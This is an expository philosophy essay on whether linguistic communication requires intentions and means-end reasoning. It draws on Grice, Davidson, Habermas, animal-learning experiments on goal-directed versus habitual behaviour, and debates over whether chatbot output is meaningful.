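# Whether linguistic communication presupposes intentions and means-end reasoning

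## The question and the argument behind it

Linguistic communication is the use of words to get something across to someone else, and people mostly do it for a purpose. Suppose a woman stops a passer-by and asks, "Is the shop open?" She wants a reply, and she expects these words to bring one because the passer-by probably speaks English, may well know the answer, and will see that she is asking. She could have used other words, but "Is the shop any good?" would have got her an opinion, and "Open the shop!" would have puzzled the passer-by.

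Described this way, she represents a state of affairs that does not yet obtain (her having been told whether the shop is open), pursues it, and chooses an utterance to bring it about. A state of affairs that an agent itself represents and pursues is an end, and choosing an action because one expects it to bring about an end is means-end reasoning. Philosophers disagree about whether everything that communicates in language has to work as she does, or whether she is just the most familiar case. If everything does, a two-year-old's request for juice or a chatbot's answer would be enough to show that whoever or whatever produced it has intentions and does some reasoning. Otherwise, perfectly good sentences could come from something that has no intentions and does no such reasoning.

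### The argument, forwards and backwards

Laid out in steps, the case for a yes runs like this:

1. Communicative acts are aimed at target states. (A target state is whatever state of affairs the act is directed at: a reply, a belief in the hearer, or simply being understood.)
2. An act aimed at a target state requires an agent that represents the state, adopts it as an end and selects means to it.
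3. This creature or system communicates.
4. So this creature or system has intentions and reasons about means.

Premise 1 sounds like common sense, at least for ordinary conversation. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) writes that cooperative speech "is purposive" and that one crucial purpose, from the speaker's own perspective, is to pass on knowledge. But he regards cooperative speech as an ideal form of communication, and Premise 1 also covers other forms, including small talk, muttering and the recorded voice in a lift.

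The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which relies on a particular view of intending. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) distinguishes intending from wanting, since people sometimes intend to exercise without wanting to, and adds that an intention normally gives the agent the problem of how to carry it out. Somebody on a sofa who intends to eat will not get to eat by staying there, so she has to change what she is doing. Similarly, the woman outside the shop intends to find out whether it is open, can't do so by standing there in silence, and solves the problem by asking. This view fits her case well but does not establish premise 2, which claims that every utterance with a target comes from somebody who has solved a problem.

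Paul Grice (1913–1988), the philosopher who analysed communication as getting one's intention recognised, had a further reason for this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), he saw people as "end-setters" who freely adopt and pursue ends under the control of reasons, and he counted a central range of voluntary conversation as an instance of that activity, which people value. This explains why someone would want speech to be guided by reasons, but it is weak evidence about how any particular sentence was produced.

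The argument also works in reverse. If premises 1 and 2 are true and something has no intentions, then it does not communicate. Few people believe that a parrot squawking "Is the shop open?" is asking anything, and the reversed argument gives a reason, since the parrot presumably isn't trying to get an answer. Both directions are equally valid, so which one to follow depends on whether one is surer that the thing communicates or that it lacks intentions.

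Philosophers have argued in both directions about language models, the text-predicting neural networks that power chatbots. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that literal meaning needs certain intentions and that language models cannot plausibly have them, so their outputs are meaningless. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues more narrowly that the models cannot perform speech acts, such as asserting or promising, because they lack a grasp of other minds.

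Stone and Stojnić (2026) state the clash most clearly in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They list three statements that cannot all be true: chatbot talk is meaningful; chatbots must have communicative intentions for their utterances to be meaningful; chatbots have no communicative intentions. Someone who argues forwards rejects the third statement, and someone who argues backwards rejects the first. Stone and Stojnić keep both and reject the second, so there is an alternative to either crediting chatbots with minds or dismissing their output as meaningless.

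### Meaning something, and getting it across

The three statements are about being meaningful, whereas the numbered argument is about communicating. Those are different things, and "meaningful" itself covers two.

Sentence meaning is what the words mean in the language, whatever the speaker has in mind. Speaker meaning is what a speaker means by an utterance on a particular occasion. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, someone at dinner says "Can you pass the salt?" The sentence is a question about the hearer's abilities, but the speaker means that the hearer should pass the salt.

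Speaker meaning does not require sentences. If a woman is asked how she is feeling and pulls a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag, she means that she is not well, though no convention gives aspirin bottles that meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Speech Acts* describes two hunters who share no language. One acts out a path of attack, and by doing so means that the other is to approach the mammoth from behind.

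Someone can also understand and follow an instruction that the speaker never meant to give them. Stone and Stojnić imagine a doctor who accidentally texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm," a message meant for the doctor's child. The nurse administers a test at four and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. The words had their ordinary meaning and the nurse understood them, but the doctor did not intend to tell the nurse to administer a test.

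Armstrong (2021), in *Communication before communicative intentions*, points out that communication is a relation between a sender who acts and a receiver who responds, whereas an agent can mean something without a response or even an audience. People write diaries and practise speeches in empty rooms. If the passer-by outside the shop is wearing headphones and walks on, the woman has meant a question but communicated nothing. There was no uptake, which is the hearer's understanding of what was said and of what kind of act it was. On Grice's account, an attempt to communicate succeeds exactly when the hearer recognises the speaker's intention.

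A result about speaker meaning therefore does not automatically carry over to communication. Suppose Grice was right that to mean something just is to have a certain complicated intention. Then whatever means something has intentions, more or less by definition. Concluding that whatever communicates has intentions requires the further premise that nothing communicates unless it means something in the speaker's sense, and a defender of the numbered argument has to give a reason to believe that premise. The nurse's case casts doubt on it, because a message passed from one person to another and had an effect through its ordinary meaning, without any matching intention towards the person who received it. One can reply that the doctor and the nurse did not really communicate, and that this was a mishap which looked like communication from one end. That may be right, but it uses "communicate" in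 a demanding sense, and the defender has to keep to that sense throughout the argument.

### Three places where the argument can slip

The word "communicate" has at least three senses. In the weakest, it means transferring information. Armstrong notes that bacteria and cells in the body communicate chemically, with no psychology involved. People also give away information without meaning to. Somebody might work out from a colleague's nervous twitches and the fragments on the floor that the colleague broke the cup, which is different from the colleague saying so. In a stronger sense, to communicate is to use a language, producing sentences that other users understand. In the strongest sense, it is to mean something and convey it.

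In the weak sense, premise 3 is easy to establish, since almost anything alive satisfies it, but premise 2 is untenable, because bacteria do not select means. In the strongest sense, premise 2 is plausible, but premise 3 is as hard to establish as the conclusion. Anyone who doubts that an ape or a chatbot has intentions will equally doubt that it means anything, and will want the intentions established first. With the middle sense, someone could learn something new from the argument. We can observe whether a thing produces sentences that others understand without first settling what is in its mind, and it is not obvious whether it needs intentions to do so.

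"Aimed at" can refer to an agent's own aim or to a function, the effect for which a trait, signal or device was selected or designed, whether or not its user represents that effect. A departures board at a station is aimed at informing passengers in the functional sense, though it neither represents that outcome nor prefers it. If "aimed at" refers to function, premise 1 is true of a huge range of things, but premise 2 is false of many of them. If it refers to the agent's own aim, premise 2 is close to a truism, since an agent that pursues a state of affairs does represent it, but premise 1 becomes the contested claim. Someone who accepts premise 1 because signals obviously have functions, and premise 2 because people who pursue things obviously have them in mind, is using "aimed at" in two different senses, so the premises don't together support the conclusion.

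The ambiguity also occurs in human speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a station employee who reads out "The next London train departs at 4 pm" and does not care whether any passenger believes it. The announcement is aimed at informing passengers, even though the employee's own aim is to do what the job requires.

"Requires" is also ambiguous. An intention might be necessary in each act, as a general capacity of whoever communicates, or somewhere in the history behind the utterance. Some acts do seem to involve means-end reasoning. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an oncoming driver flashes her lights at night, and the other driver reasons that she must want him to believe his lights are off, so they probably are. She had a result in mind and found a way to achieve it. But the same entry concedes that its own sentences were not produced this way,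 since "the words just occurred to us as we wrote them". It takes Grice's claim to be about how speakers could reason "in principle if not in fact".

It is hard to say how much this concession weakens premise 2. Armstrong, who opposes the Gricean view as a general theory of communication, allows that the intentions in question can be tacit, so people's failure to notice any planning is weak evidence that none takes place. It does seem safe to say that the people who wrote those sentences *could* have planned them. In a bank's form letter, by contrast, the process that fills in the customer's name cannot plan anything. If intentions are necessary for the letter to be meaningful, they are the intentions of the people who designed the system.

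### Four claims about what communication requires

Distinguishing these readings separates the question of whether linguistic communication presupposes intentions and means-end reasoning into four claims of different strength.

According to the *recognition claim*, every act of linguistic communication requires a communicative intention in Grice's sense, which is an intention to produce a response in a hearer by way of the hearer's recognising that intention. As Armstrong explains, an agent with such an intention needs the capacity for metarepresentation (representing a representation, as when one has a belief about another's belief) and for means-end reasoning about how an utterance will change someone's mind. He argues against a broader thesis, that *all* psychologically mediated communication requires communicative intentions, but grants that the specifically human use of richly structured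 languages may still require them. Evidence from animal calls can therefore refute the broader thesis without refuting the recognition claim, which concerns only language.

The weaker *goal claim* is that every act of linguistic communication requires the speaker to choose the utterance as a means to some end, but the end need not concern anyone's mind. The bored station employee meets this requirement by reading out the departures to keep the job. So does a child who says "juice" to get juice and has no view about what her mother believes.

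Under the *capacity claim*, a communicator must be able to form intentions and reason about how to achieve them, but may make a particular utterance without doing either. People talk in their sleep, and a poker player who intends to bet but says "check" has still checked. These people can form intentions, so neither case shows that something with no intentions at all could be a speaker.

According to the *origin claim*, intentions are necessary somewhere in the history or design of a language or system, but not in whatever produces the utterance. The stock example is the form letter. Stone and Stojnić report as conventional wisdom that the meaning of such texts derives from the system's design. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* extends the idea to language models, whose outputs would then have a derivative meaning that rests on design intentions. Stone and Stojnić reject this extension because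 no designer determines which references a chatbot's sentences will contain.

The recognition claim entails the goal claim, because intending to produce a response by means of an utterance is one way of having an end and choosing the utterance as a means to it. Assuming that pursuing an end in this way amounts to having an intention, the goal claim entails the capacity claim. If every act of communication involves choosing a means to an end, anything that communicates even once is able to make such a choice. Neither entailment holds in reverse. The origin claim conflicts with these three claims, since it allows the producer of an utterance to lack the capacity they require. One can also reject all four by holding that a language could arise and work without intentions at any point.

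Evidence that refutes one claim in the series also refutes any stronger claim. A speaker who wants juice but has no concept of belief would refute only the recognition claim. An utterance that communicates but serves none of the speaker's ends would refute both the goal claim and the recognition claim, but not the capacity claim. Refuting all three would require something that communicates in language but cannot form intentions, and even that would be compatible with the origin claim.

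The claims also differ in what can be inferred from an act of communication. If the goal claim is true, a genuine act of communication shows that there was a goal behind that act. If only the capacity claim is true, the act shows that the speaker can form intentions, but leaves open whether any were involved in that case. The origin claim supports a conclusion about the people who shaped the language or built the system, but not about whatever produced the words.

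## What a speaker is trying to bring about

The goal claim doesn't specify which goal a speaker's words serve, and even a simple utterance may serve several. When the woman outside the shop stops a passer-by, she is presumably trying to get him to hear, understand and answer her, so that she can find out whether the shop is open and buy some bread. Someone who says that "the" purpose of her question is a reply, or mutual understanding, picks out one of these goals and leaves out the rest.

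### From being heard to buying bread

The states are easiest to tell apart when communication fails. A passer-by in headphones doesn't hear the question, while one who knows no English hears it but doesn't understand the words. A listener can also understand every word and still miss what the speaker is doing with them. The philosopher Donald Davidson (1997), in *Komunikacja i konwencje*, the Polish translation of his essay "Communication and Convention", imagines an actor who shouts "Fire!" as convincingly as he can in a scene with a fire in it. Then a real fire breaks out and he shouts "Fire!" again, but the spectators think he is still acting. They hear him and know what the word means, but there is no uptake, because they don't realise that he is warning them. Kissine, in *From Utterances to Speech Acts*, gives an everyday example of the same problem, in which anyone who is told "You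 leave tomorrow morning" needs to know whether it is an assertion, an order or a promise.

Uptake doesn't guarantee that the hearer will respond as the speaker wants. People can understand a warning and not believe it, or understand an order and disobey it. The passer-by may understand that the woman is asking him something and just shrug.

J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher whose lectures founded the study of speech acts, named the two sides of this distinction. An *illocutionary act* is what a speaker does in saying something, such as asking, warning or promising. A *perlocutionary act* is what she brings about by saying it, such as persuading or alarming someone, or getting an answer from him. The woman has asked once the passer-by understands that she is asking, whatever he does next, but whether she gets an answer also depends on him.

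An utterance can have perlocutionary effects that are not among the speaker's ends, including many she never had in mind. Her question might remind the passer-by that he is out of milk, and her tone of voice might alarm someone who didn't understand a word of it.

The effects a speaker intends usually come in an order. Davidson, in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, tests for this order with the phrase "in order to". In his example, Diogenes asks Alexander the Great to stop blocking his sunlight. Diogenes utters certain words in order to have Alexander interpret them as a wish that he move, in order to get him to move, and (Davidson supposes) in order to leave posterity a good anecdote. The meaning Diogenes wants Alexander to find in the words comes first. Lepore and Ludwig, in *The Reality of Language*, describe this "first meaning" as the basis for any further effects the speaker achieves.

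Harris, in *Intention Recognition as the Mechanism of Human Communication*, treats the same order as an act of planning. A speaker who says "buy me a drink" intends the hearer to form an intention to buy one, as a means to getting the drink. The speaker also has to choose how to communicate this. If the two often buy each other drinks, pointing at the bar and miming may be enough. Otherwise, the speaker may have to say explicitly that the hearer should buy this round and the speaker the next.

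In this series of states, neither belief nor action is an effect that every speaker intends. The bored station employee doesn't care whether the passengers believe him, and Diogenes could get his anecdote even if Alexander stayed put. Speaks (2008), in *Davis' neo-Gricean theory*, argues that many of the problems with Grice's analysis arise because the cases in which someone means something seem to have no type of intended effect on an audience in common. The philosopher Wayne Davis concluded that one should analyse meaning through intentions of some other kind.

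Being understood is the best remaining candidate for the speaker's goal, because most of the other effects depend on it, but it could be only a side effect. A child who says "juice" might want her mother to understand her, or might just want the juice. Psychologists have tried to determine which by experiment. This problem affects the goal claim less than the recognition claim, because the goal claim requires only that each utterance have some end, not that all utterances have the same one.

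### Replies that are due and replies that people want

A question changes the passer-by's situation even if the woman doesn't care about the answer. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk, call a question and its answer an *adjacency pair*, meaning two turns by different speakers in which the first makes the second due. The sociologist Emanuel Schegloff, a founder of the field, pointed out that this makes silence noticeable. The passer-by is always leaving many things unsaid, but after the woman's question, silence counts as not answering.

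People treat a question as calling for an answer. If none comes, they wait, then repeat the question or rephrase it ("Sorry, do you know if it's open?"), and may eventually decide that the other person is deaf or rude. People who can't answer usually explain why ("I'm not from here"). If the passer-by says "Do you mean the bakery?", he has neither answered nor refused to answer. Once the woman says yes, he is still expected to answer her original question.

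The idea that a reply is due because the asker wants one fits the woman's case, but not questions and greetings in general.

- An examiner who asks when the Battle of Hastings took place wants a reply but already has the information. His end is to find out what the candidate knows, and "1067" serves that end as well as "1066" does.
- Somebody who says "Who wants another meeting?" at the end of a long meeting has used the form of a question, but no reply is due, and "I do" would probably annoy her.
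- "Hello" makes a "hello" due. A neighbour who gets no response may well feel snubbed, yet people often greet each other out of habit, and some of them would have been happier to walk past unnoticed.

The snubbed neighbour's annoyance does not show that he wanted a reply, because people also resent breaches of a norm that frustrate no aim of theirs. So a reply is due from the hearer because of what the speaker said and where. This standard applies just as much when the speaker dreads the answer, as a patient may when asking about a test result. Some philosophers base their accounts of speech acts on standards like this one, describing the commitments that speakers take on.

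What a speaker does when she gets no reply is better evidence of her ends. A woman who asks whether a shop is open, rephrases the question when nobody answers, and then stops someone else seems to want to know whether it is open. A man who says "How are you?" without slowing down doesn't seem to want an answer, though he may still have an end, such as not seeming rude. These cases show that a reply can be due without being the speaker's end, but not that anyone ever speaks without an end.

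### Davidson: always a further purpose

Davidson argues in "Communication and Convention" that linguistic utterances always serve an ulterior purpose, by which he means a purpose beyond using words with a certain meaning. People talk to inform, impress, amuse, insult, persuade, warn or remind somebody, or to help themselves calculate.

Davidson's argument starts from the idea that an act is linguistic only if it matters to the speaker what her words mean. A person who makes word-like noises because she enjoys the sound, or to send a baby to sleep, is not performing a linguistic act in this sense. When the meaning does matter to the speaker, Davidson says, she always has some ulterior intention that she means to fulfil by having her words correctly interpreted. Even someone who sets out to bore an audience needs the audience to follow what she is saying. So does a liar, since a lie deceives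 only people who understand it.

According to Davidson, we cannot work out a speaker's purpose from her words, or her words from her purpose. He calls this the autonomy of meaning. A speaker can tell a child to eat his aubergine because she wants him to eat it, because she is joking, or because she wants to look strict in front of his grandmother, and the sentence means the same each time. If Davidson is right, an observer can infer from a linguistic act that the speaker had *some* further purpose, but cannot tell which one from the literal meaning.

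The fact that meaning matters to speakers doesn't establish that they have a further purpose. Davidson mentions Aristotle's distinction between activities that are ends in themselves, like playing the flute, and activities that serve something else, like building a house. He thinks speech is like building a house. But when two old friends gossip on a bench, their talk seems to be like playing the flute. They care a great deal about what the words mean, since gossip in an unknown language would be no fun, yet they don't appear to be trying to bring about anything beyond the conversation.

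Davidson has a fairly good answer. One of the friends tells a particular story because it is funny, and leaves out the dull middle part to keep it funny. So the individual utterances have a further purpose, which is to help make the conversation enjoyable, even if the conversation itself has none. "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" allows that means need not cause their ends, and here telling the story well is part of having a good conversation, as hitting the right notes is part of playing a tune. The goal claim therefore holds for the gossips, but it is weaker than it first sounds, because the end can be whatever the speaker is in the middle of doing and need not be a later result, like bread or an answer.

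### Habermas: understanding is not an effect

The German social theorist Jürgen Habermas objects to analysing understanding in terms of means and ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, his early work contrasted "work" with "interaction". Work covers instrumental and strategic action, in which people rationally choose efficient means, and interaction covers communicative action. *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) develops the contrast. Strategic actors are oriented towards success and treat other people as opponents or instruments whose decisions they try to influence, while communicative actors are oriented towards reaching understanding. Habermas regards reaching understanding as the purpose inherent in language.

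Habermas's word for what a speaker is trying to bring about, *Verständigung*, can mean understanding or coming to an agreement, and his argument relies on the second meaning. A hearer who reaches an understanding with a speaker accepts what she says for reasons, and was free to object that it is false, that she has no right to say it, or that she doesn't mean it. Threats, bribes and tricks can make him behave as if he agreed, but he would not regard the result as agreement once he saw how it had come about. So a speaker can't produce agreement the way she can warm a room by lighting the stove, and can only make a claim and leave the response to the hearer.

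Habermas adds that strategic speech depends on communicative speech. A swindler's story works only if the victim takes it for ordinary, honest speech. The woman at the shop could announce her purpose without undermining it, but the swindler would ruin the scheme by doing the same.

Part of this argument fails if "understanding" just means uptake. In *Gricean Communication, Joint Action, and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Moore replies to writers who hold that Gricean communication is essentially something that speaker and hearer do together, like line dancing. He agrees that it often is, as when a customer points and asks for "one of those", the assistant asks whether she means the croissants or the pains au chocolat, and they sort it out. But Moore argues that interpreting an utterance is sometimes automatic, and asks whether a man who shouts insults at a stranger from a bridge is really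 engaged in a joint project with him. The stranger probably understands whether he wants to or not, so his uptake is an effect that the man has on him.

Agreement is harder to treat in this way, and Habermas has a point about which means are available, but it doesn't follow that means-end reasoning is absent. A man who proposes marriage usually wants a freely given yes. He chooses the moment and his words with some care to get one, and he rules out blackmail because it couldn't produce one. Harris makes room for the difference within an account based on planning. He says communicative intentions differ from less cooperative ways of changing people's minds because the speaker intends the hearer's recognition of the intention to be part of the means.

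A defender of Habermas could say that this misses the difference in attitude. A suitor is acting strategically if he treats a refusal as an obstacle and starts thinking about which of her friends to lobby, but not if he treats it as her answer and would change his own plans if she gave a good reason. That difference is important for Habermas's social theory, but both suitors have ends and chose their words to serve them. Tugendhat (1985) opens *Habermas on Communicative Action* by asking what place communicative actions have among actions in general, and on this point Habermas himself concedes that communicative action is goal-directed too. His distinction is therefore compatible with the goal claim. If anything, he requires more of a communicator than the goal claim does, since a communicator must also be able to give up an end when it hears a good objection.

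### Speech with nobody there

People also use meaningful words when nobody is listening. The Open University's *Language and thought*, a free philosophy course, tests Grice's account against three cases: writing a diary, telling one's dog how enviable its carefree life is, and Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The philosopher Max Black added rehearsing a speech and remarking "What a lovely day!" to nobody.

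One response is to identify a hearer in each of these cases. A secret diary, like a shopping list, is addressed to its author's future self, and Davidson says the same of notes and prepared speeches. For someone talking to a dog, the Open University suggests an imaginary dog that knows English, and for soliloquies it suggests a god or posterity. Hamlet's case is probably easier, because the actor has a theatre audience to reach even though nobody is listening within the story. The dog is a harder case because Davidson endorses the philosopher Keith Donnellan's point that nobody can intend to accomplish something by a means she believes could not lead to it. An owner who knows that her dog can't follow her remarks therefore can't intend it to understand them, and it seems a stretch to say that she has an imaginary dog in mind.

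Davidson doesn't claim that the person who says "What a lovely day!" is addressing anyone. He says that it still matters which words she uses, so there must be some reason for using those words rather than others. No doubt there is, but Davidson needs that reason to be a purpose, and a reason can explain an utterance without being a purpose. If someone hits her thumb with a hammer and says "Damn!", the fact that "damn" is a swear word helps to explain why she said it, but she need not have selected it to bring anything about.

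Harris, who defends a broadly Gricean view, considers people who say "please don't rain" to a cloudy sky or "start, damn you!" to a car. He suggests that they may be momentarily irrational, acting in ways that make no sense given what they believe. He also denies that someone rehearsing a speech means anything by it, just as someone practising the steps of a dance isn't dancing. But he admits that these answers can seem ad hoc, and that they don't explain what people are doing when they talk like this or why words are useful for it.

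Brian Loar, originally one of the Gricean programme's main defenders, also raised a deeper worry. People work out ideas on a word processor, think aloud and talk silently to themselves. Loar could see no conceptual reason why these uses of language should depend on communication, and he thought it possible that people's beliefs and intentions themselves depend on having learned a language. In that case, one could not explain what words mean by starting from intentions to communicate. This was one of his reasons for retreating to a weaker thesis.

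Harris's own answer appeals to the machinery these activities use. On his account, a planning system in the mind sends instructions to a separate language system, which turns them into an utterance. The same kind of instructions can serve an intention to communicate in conversation or an intention to pretend in rehearsal, where the speaker imagines an audience and can listen to the result and improve it. A person who mutters a phone number until she finds a pen keeps it in memory by feeding her language system's output back into it. Harris thinks silent speech works similarly, except that the last step, moving the mouth, is suppressed. He cites evidence that the rehearsal that keeps words in memory shares machinery with speaking: repeating a single syllable aloud substantially disrupts verbal short-term memory, and similar-sounding words are harder to retain.

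If this is right, speech without an audience doesn't count against the view that people communicate by recognising intentions. A system that serves communication can have other uses, and the recognition claim is only about acts of communication. A woman muttering a phone number when she is alone is not communicating with anyone. The goal claim even seems to extend to many of these cases, because she has an end and the muttering is her means to it. "Please don't rain" fits the goal claim less well. The speaker wants the rain to hold off but doesn't expect the words to achieve that. If they are a means to anything, it must be something else, such as relief, and it is doubtful that she was aiming for relief.

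Talking to clarify a thought raises a different difficulty, because the speaker can't choose words to fit a thought she hasn't yet worked out. On a hypothesis that Harris calls speculative, the planning system sends an imprecise instruction, and the language system fills the gaps more or less arbitrarily, since it has to produce some words in some order. The speaker then interprets her own sentence, finds it more precise than what she started with, and may adopt it as her thought or try again. She speaks as a means to an end, which is to clarify her thought. But on this hypothesis she did not choose all of her words as means to that end, because some came from a process that had no access to it.

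## What it takes to have an end and choose a means

A child who says "juice" to get juice seems to have an end and to pick a word that serves it. A parrot might also say "juice" when it is thirsty and get juice as a result, and an observer might notice no difference. Whether the parrot has an end depends on why it says the word. The possible explanations range from ones that require very little sophistication to ones that require as much as the woman outside the shop has.

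### Four ways to ask for a drink

As a chick, the parrot called to its parents when it needed food or water. Its calls had a function, because natural selection favoured chicks whose calls got them fed. This selection explains the calling without supposing that any chick represents being fed. The explanation doesn't even imply that a chick would call less if its parents stopped responding.

The adult parrot's behaviour may also track reward. Perhaps it once said "juice" by chance, got some juice, and has said it more often ever since. The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the Law of Effect to explain this kind of learning. *Lecture 02* (Butterfill, 2022) explains that, under this law, a rewarding outcome strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, so that the situation triggers the response in future. The juice strengthens the connection but is not part of it. A parrot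 that learned this way says "juice" when its owner stands by the fridge because saying it has brought a reward before, and it need not be thinking of juice.

A parrot acts in a goal-directed way if it says "juice" because it wants juice now and represents the word as bringing juice. It has an intention, in the sense of a commitment, if it has settled on getting juice and this decision shapes what it does next. It would then look for another way to get juice if the word didn't work, and would avoid anything that would stop it from getting any.

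All of these parrots could say the same word at the same moment. To find out which one is in the kitchen, we have to change something, such as what the parrot gets for saying the word or how much it likes juice, and see whether it keeps saying it.

### The rat and the spoiled pellets

Anthony Dickinson, a Cambridge psychologist, and his colleagues worked out how to test rats for goal-directed behaviour. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, call behaviour goal-directed if it rests on a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. *GOALIATH*, which sets out another theory of goal-directed behaviour, treats some of the theory in these criteria as unnecessary. The words "belief" and "desire" may well suggest too much, but the experiments don't depend on them. The experiments test whether an act depends on a represented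 link between act and outcome, and on the outcome's current value to the animal.

In the classic experiment, published in 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food pellet, either sugar or grain, and gave them the other type regardless of what they did. Then they took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two types, until the rats refused to eat it. Finally, they put the lever back and counted how often the rats pressed it, without delivering any pellets.

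The rats pressed the lever less if the experimenters had taught them to dislike the pellet it used to produce than if they had taught them to dislike the free one. All the rats had been ill and had lost their taste for one type of pellet, so neither sickness nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference. Pressing had never given them a pellet they disliked, because the lever was absent while they learned the dislike and the pellets were absent during the test. So the rats must have remembered which pellet the lever produced and combined that memory with their new dislike. A mere connection between seeing the lever and pressing it wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't include which pellet pressing produces.

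The rats with the spoiled pellet pressed less, but they did not stop. Butterfill finds this puzzling because spoiling the pellet should not have affected a habit, yet it is odd that rats pursuing a goal pressed at all. He proposes that a goal-directed process and a habitual process both control the action. We therefore can't always sort individual acts into those done for an end and those that are not, and this could be true of utterances too.

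The other standard test, contingency degradation, leaves the reward as attractive as ever but breaks its link with the action. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual procedure. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and then the experimenters start delivering the same food whether or not it presses. The animal presses less, which indicates that it tracks what its action contributes. Psychologists measure this contribution as ΔP, the probability of the outcome after the action minus its probability without the action. If the parrot gets juice 90% of the times it asks and 10% of the times it doesn't, ΔP is 0.8. If its owner starts leaving juice out all day, ΔP falls to about zero, and a parrot that asks only to get juice no longer has a reason to ask.

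### What practice does

Rats that have recently learned to press a lever for food press less after the food is devalued, but Adams found that rats with enough training kept pressing as much. They went on working for food that they would not have eaten. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit, and it seems to be what the Law of Effect describes.

Repetition alone doesn't explain why an action becomes a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that about 360 rewarded responses could produce a habit in rats that were free to press a lever throughout long sessions. But when pressing was rewarded only during a 30-second tone, rats were still goal-directed after roughly 1,054 rewards. These rats got nothing during half of the tones. When Bouton and his colleagues made sure that rats earned at least one pellet during every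 tone, the rats did develop a habit. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. If the same holds for parrots, a parrot whose owner always grants its requests is more likely to start asking out of habit than one whose owner grants them half the time.

Perez and Dickinson emphasise how closely effort and reward are correlated. If every press of a lever has the same chance of producing food, pressing twice as fast brings twice as much. But if food becomes available only after a certain time has passed, pressing faster soon makes little difference. Rats trained on the timed schedule tended to keep pressing after the food had lost its value, even when each press was as likely to produce food as it was for rats trained on the other schedule. Having a choice seems to counteract this, since rats that had learned to press two levers for two different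 rewards, each available only at intervals, pressed less for a reward that had lost its value. As Dickinson concludes, the same activity can be an action or a habit depending on the training.

Laboratory evidence that people form habits through practice is surprisingly weak. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025), 50 students pressed keys in response to shapes on a screen. At first, pressing brought coins with a probability of 0.6 and waiting brought none. Later, the probability was still 0.6 for pressing but 0.9 for waiting, so the students did better by not pressing. They had practised four times as much with one shape as with another, but this made no difference. Average response rates fell from 0.90 to 0.38 for the heavily practised shape and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. Two further experiments also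 found no effect of extra practice.

Devaluation experiments with people have had similar results. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, trained 107 students for either one day or three, then turned one reward into a loss of money. The extra training had no effect. Some students kept working for the devalued reward, but this was more common among those who had misunderstood the instructions about its new value. Those students may well have been pursuing a good end with wrong information.

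Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also mention experiments in which people acted out of habit when they had to respond very fast, but not when the same people had more time. People often talk quickly, so the failure to produce habits in people pressing keys at their own pace doesn't show that somebody who says "fine, thanks" for the ten-thousandth time is pursuing an end, though the number of repetitions doesn't rule it out.

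### Two parrots and some bad juice

An animal can choose well without representing what it will get. Suppose, for example, that two parrots can each say "water" or "juice". Nine times out of ten, their owner brings what they ask for. Juice is worth 10 to each parrot, and water is worth 6.

The *recording parrot* stores one number for each word, which reflects how well the word has worked out so far. After each request, it adjusts the number by a fifth of the difference between what it got and what it had stored:

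new value = old value + 0.2 × (value received − old value)

Eventually, the numbers stay close to 9 for "juice" (0.9 × 10) and 5.4 for "water" (0.9 × 6). The parrot says whichever word has the higher number.

The *predicting parrot* represents that saying "juice" brings juice and saying "water" brings water, each with a probability of 0.9. It separately represents how much it values each drink now, and stores no value for the words themselves. When it is thirsty, it multiplies each probability by the value of the drink and gets 9 for "juice" and 5.4 for "water". Both parrots therefore say "juice", and a listener could not tell them apart.

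One night, somebody leaves spoiled juice beside the cages. Both parrots drink it and get sick, and from then on neither wants juice. They hadn't asked for this juice, so saying "juice" has never led to a bad result for either of them.

The next morning, the predicting parrot works out that "juice" is now worth 0.9 × 0 = 0. Since "water" is still worth 5.4, it asks for water. The recording parrot still has a 9 stored for "juice", so it asks for juice, which it will then refuse. It changes its request only after asking for juice has repeatedly brought no reward.

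| Request after the illness | Recording parrot's stored value for "juice" | Recording parrot says | Predicting parrot says |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | "juice" | "water" |
| 2 | 7.20 | "juice" | "water" |
| 3 | 5.76 | "juice" | "water" |
| 4 | 4.61 | "water" | "water" |

Computer scientists call the recording parrot's kind of learning *model-free* and the predicting parrot's kind *model-based*, because only the predicting parrot uses a model of what leads to what. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates a similar change, in which an artificial agent's reward for pressing a lever falls from 1 to −1 when the food becomes poisonous.

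Contingency degradation distinguishes the two parrots less clearly. If the owner starts leaving good juice out all day, the predicting parrot has to learn that juice now comes without asking. The recording parrot could adapt too, if it also stores a number for keeping quiet and gets some juice while quiet. Devaluation is clearer because the parrots learn about the juice without learning anything new about the word.

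Before the illness, the recording parrot always chose the better word, although it never represented a drink it did not yet have. The 9 it stored for "juice" could equally have come from a word that got it peanuts. Even if the number counts as a prediction, because it estimates how much reward the word will bring, it is a prediction only of how good the outcome will be, not of what the outcome will be. Getting juice was a target state of the parrot's behaviour, in the sense that the parrot learned the word because it produced juice, but it was not the parrot's end.

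So successful choice need not involve representing a future state, and premise 2 is false if a request counts as "aimed at" whatever result made the speaker learn it. A record of well-chosen words is not enough to show that a speaker has an end. The best evidence would be that the words change when the outcome loses its value, before the speaker has had a chance to learn from failure. Researchers can run this kind of test on language models as well as on rats.

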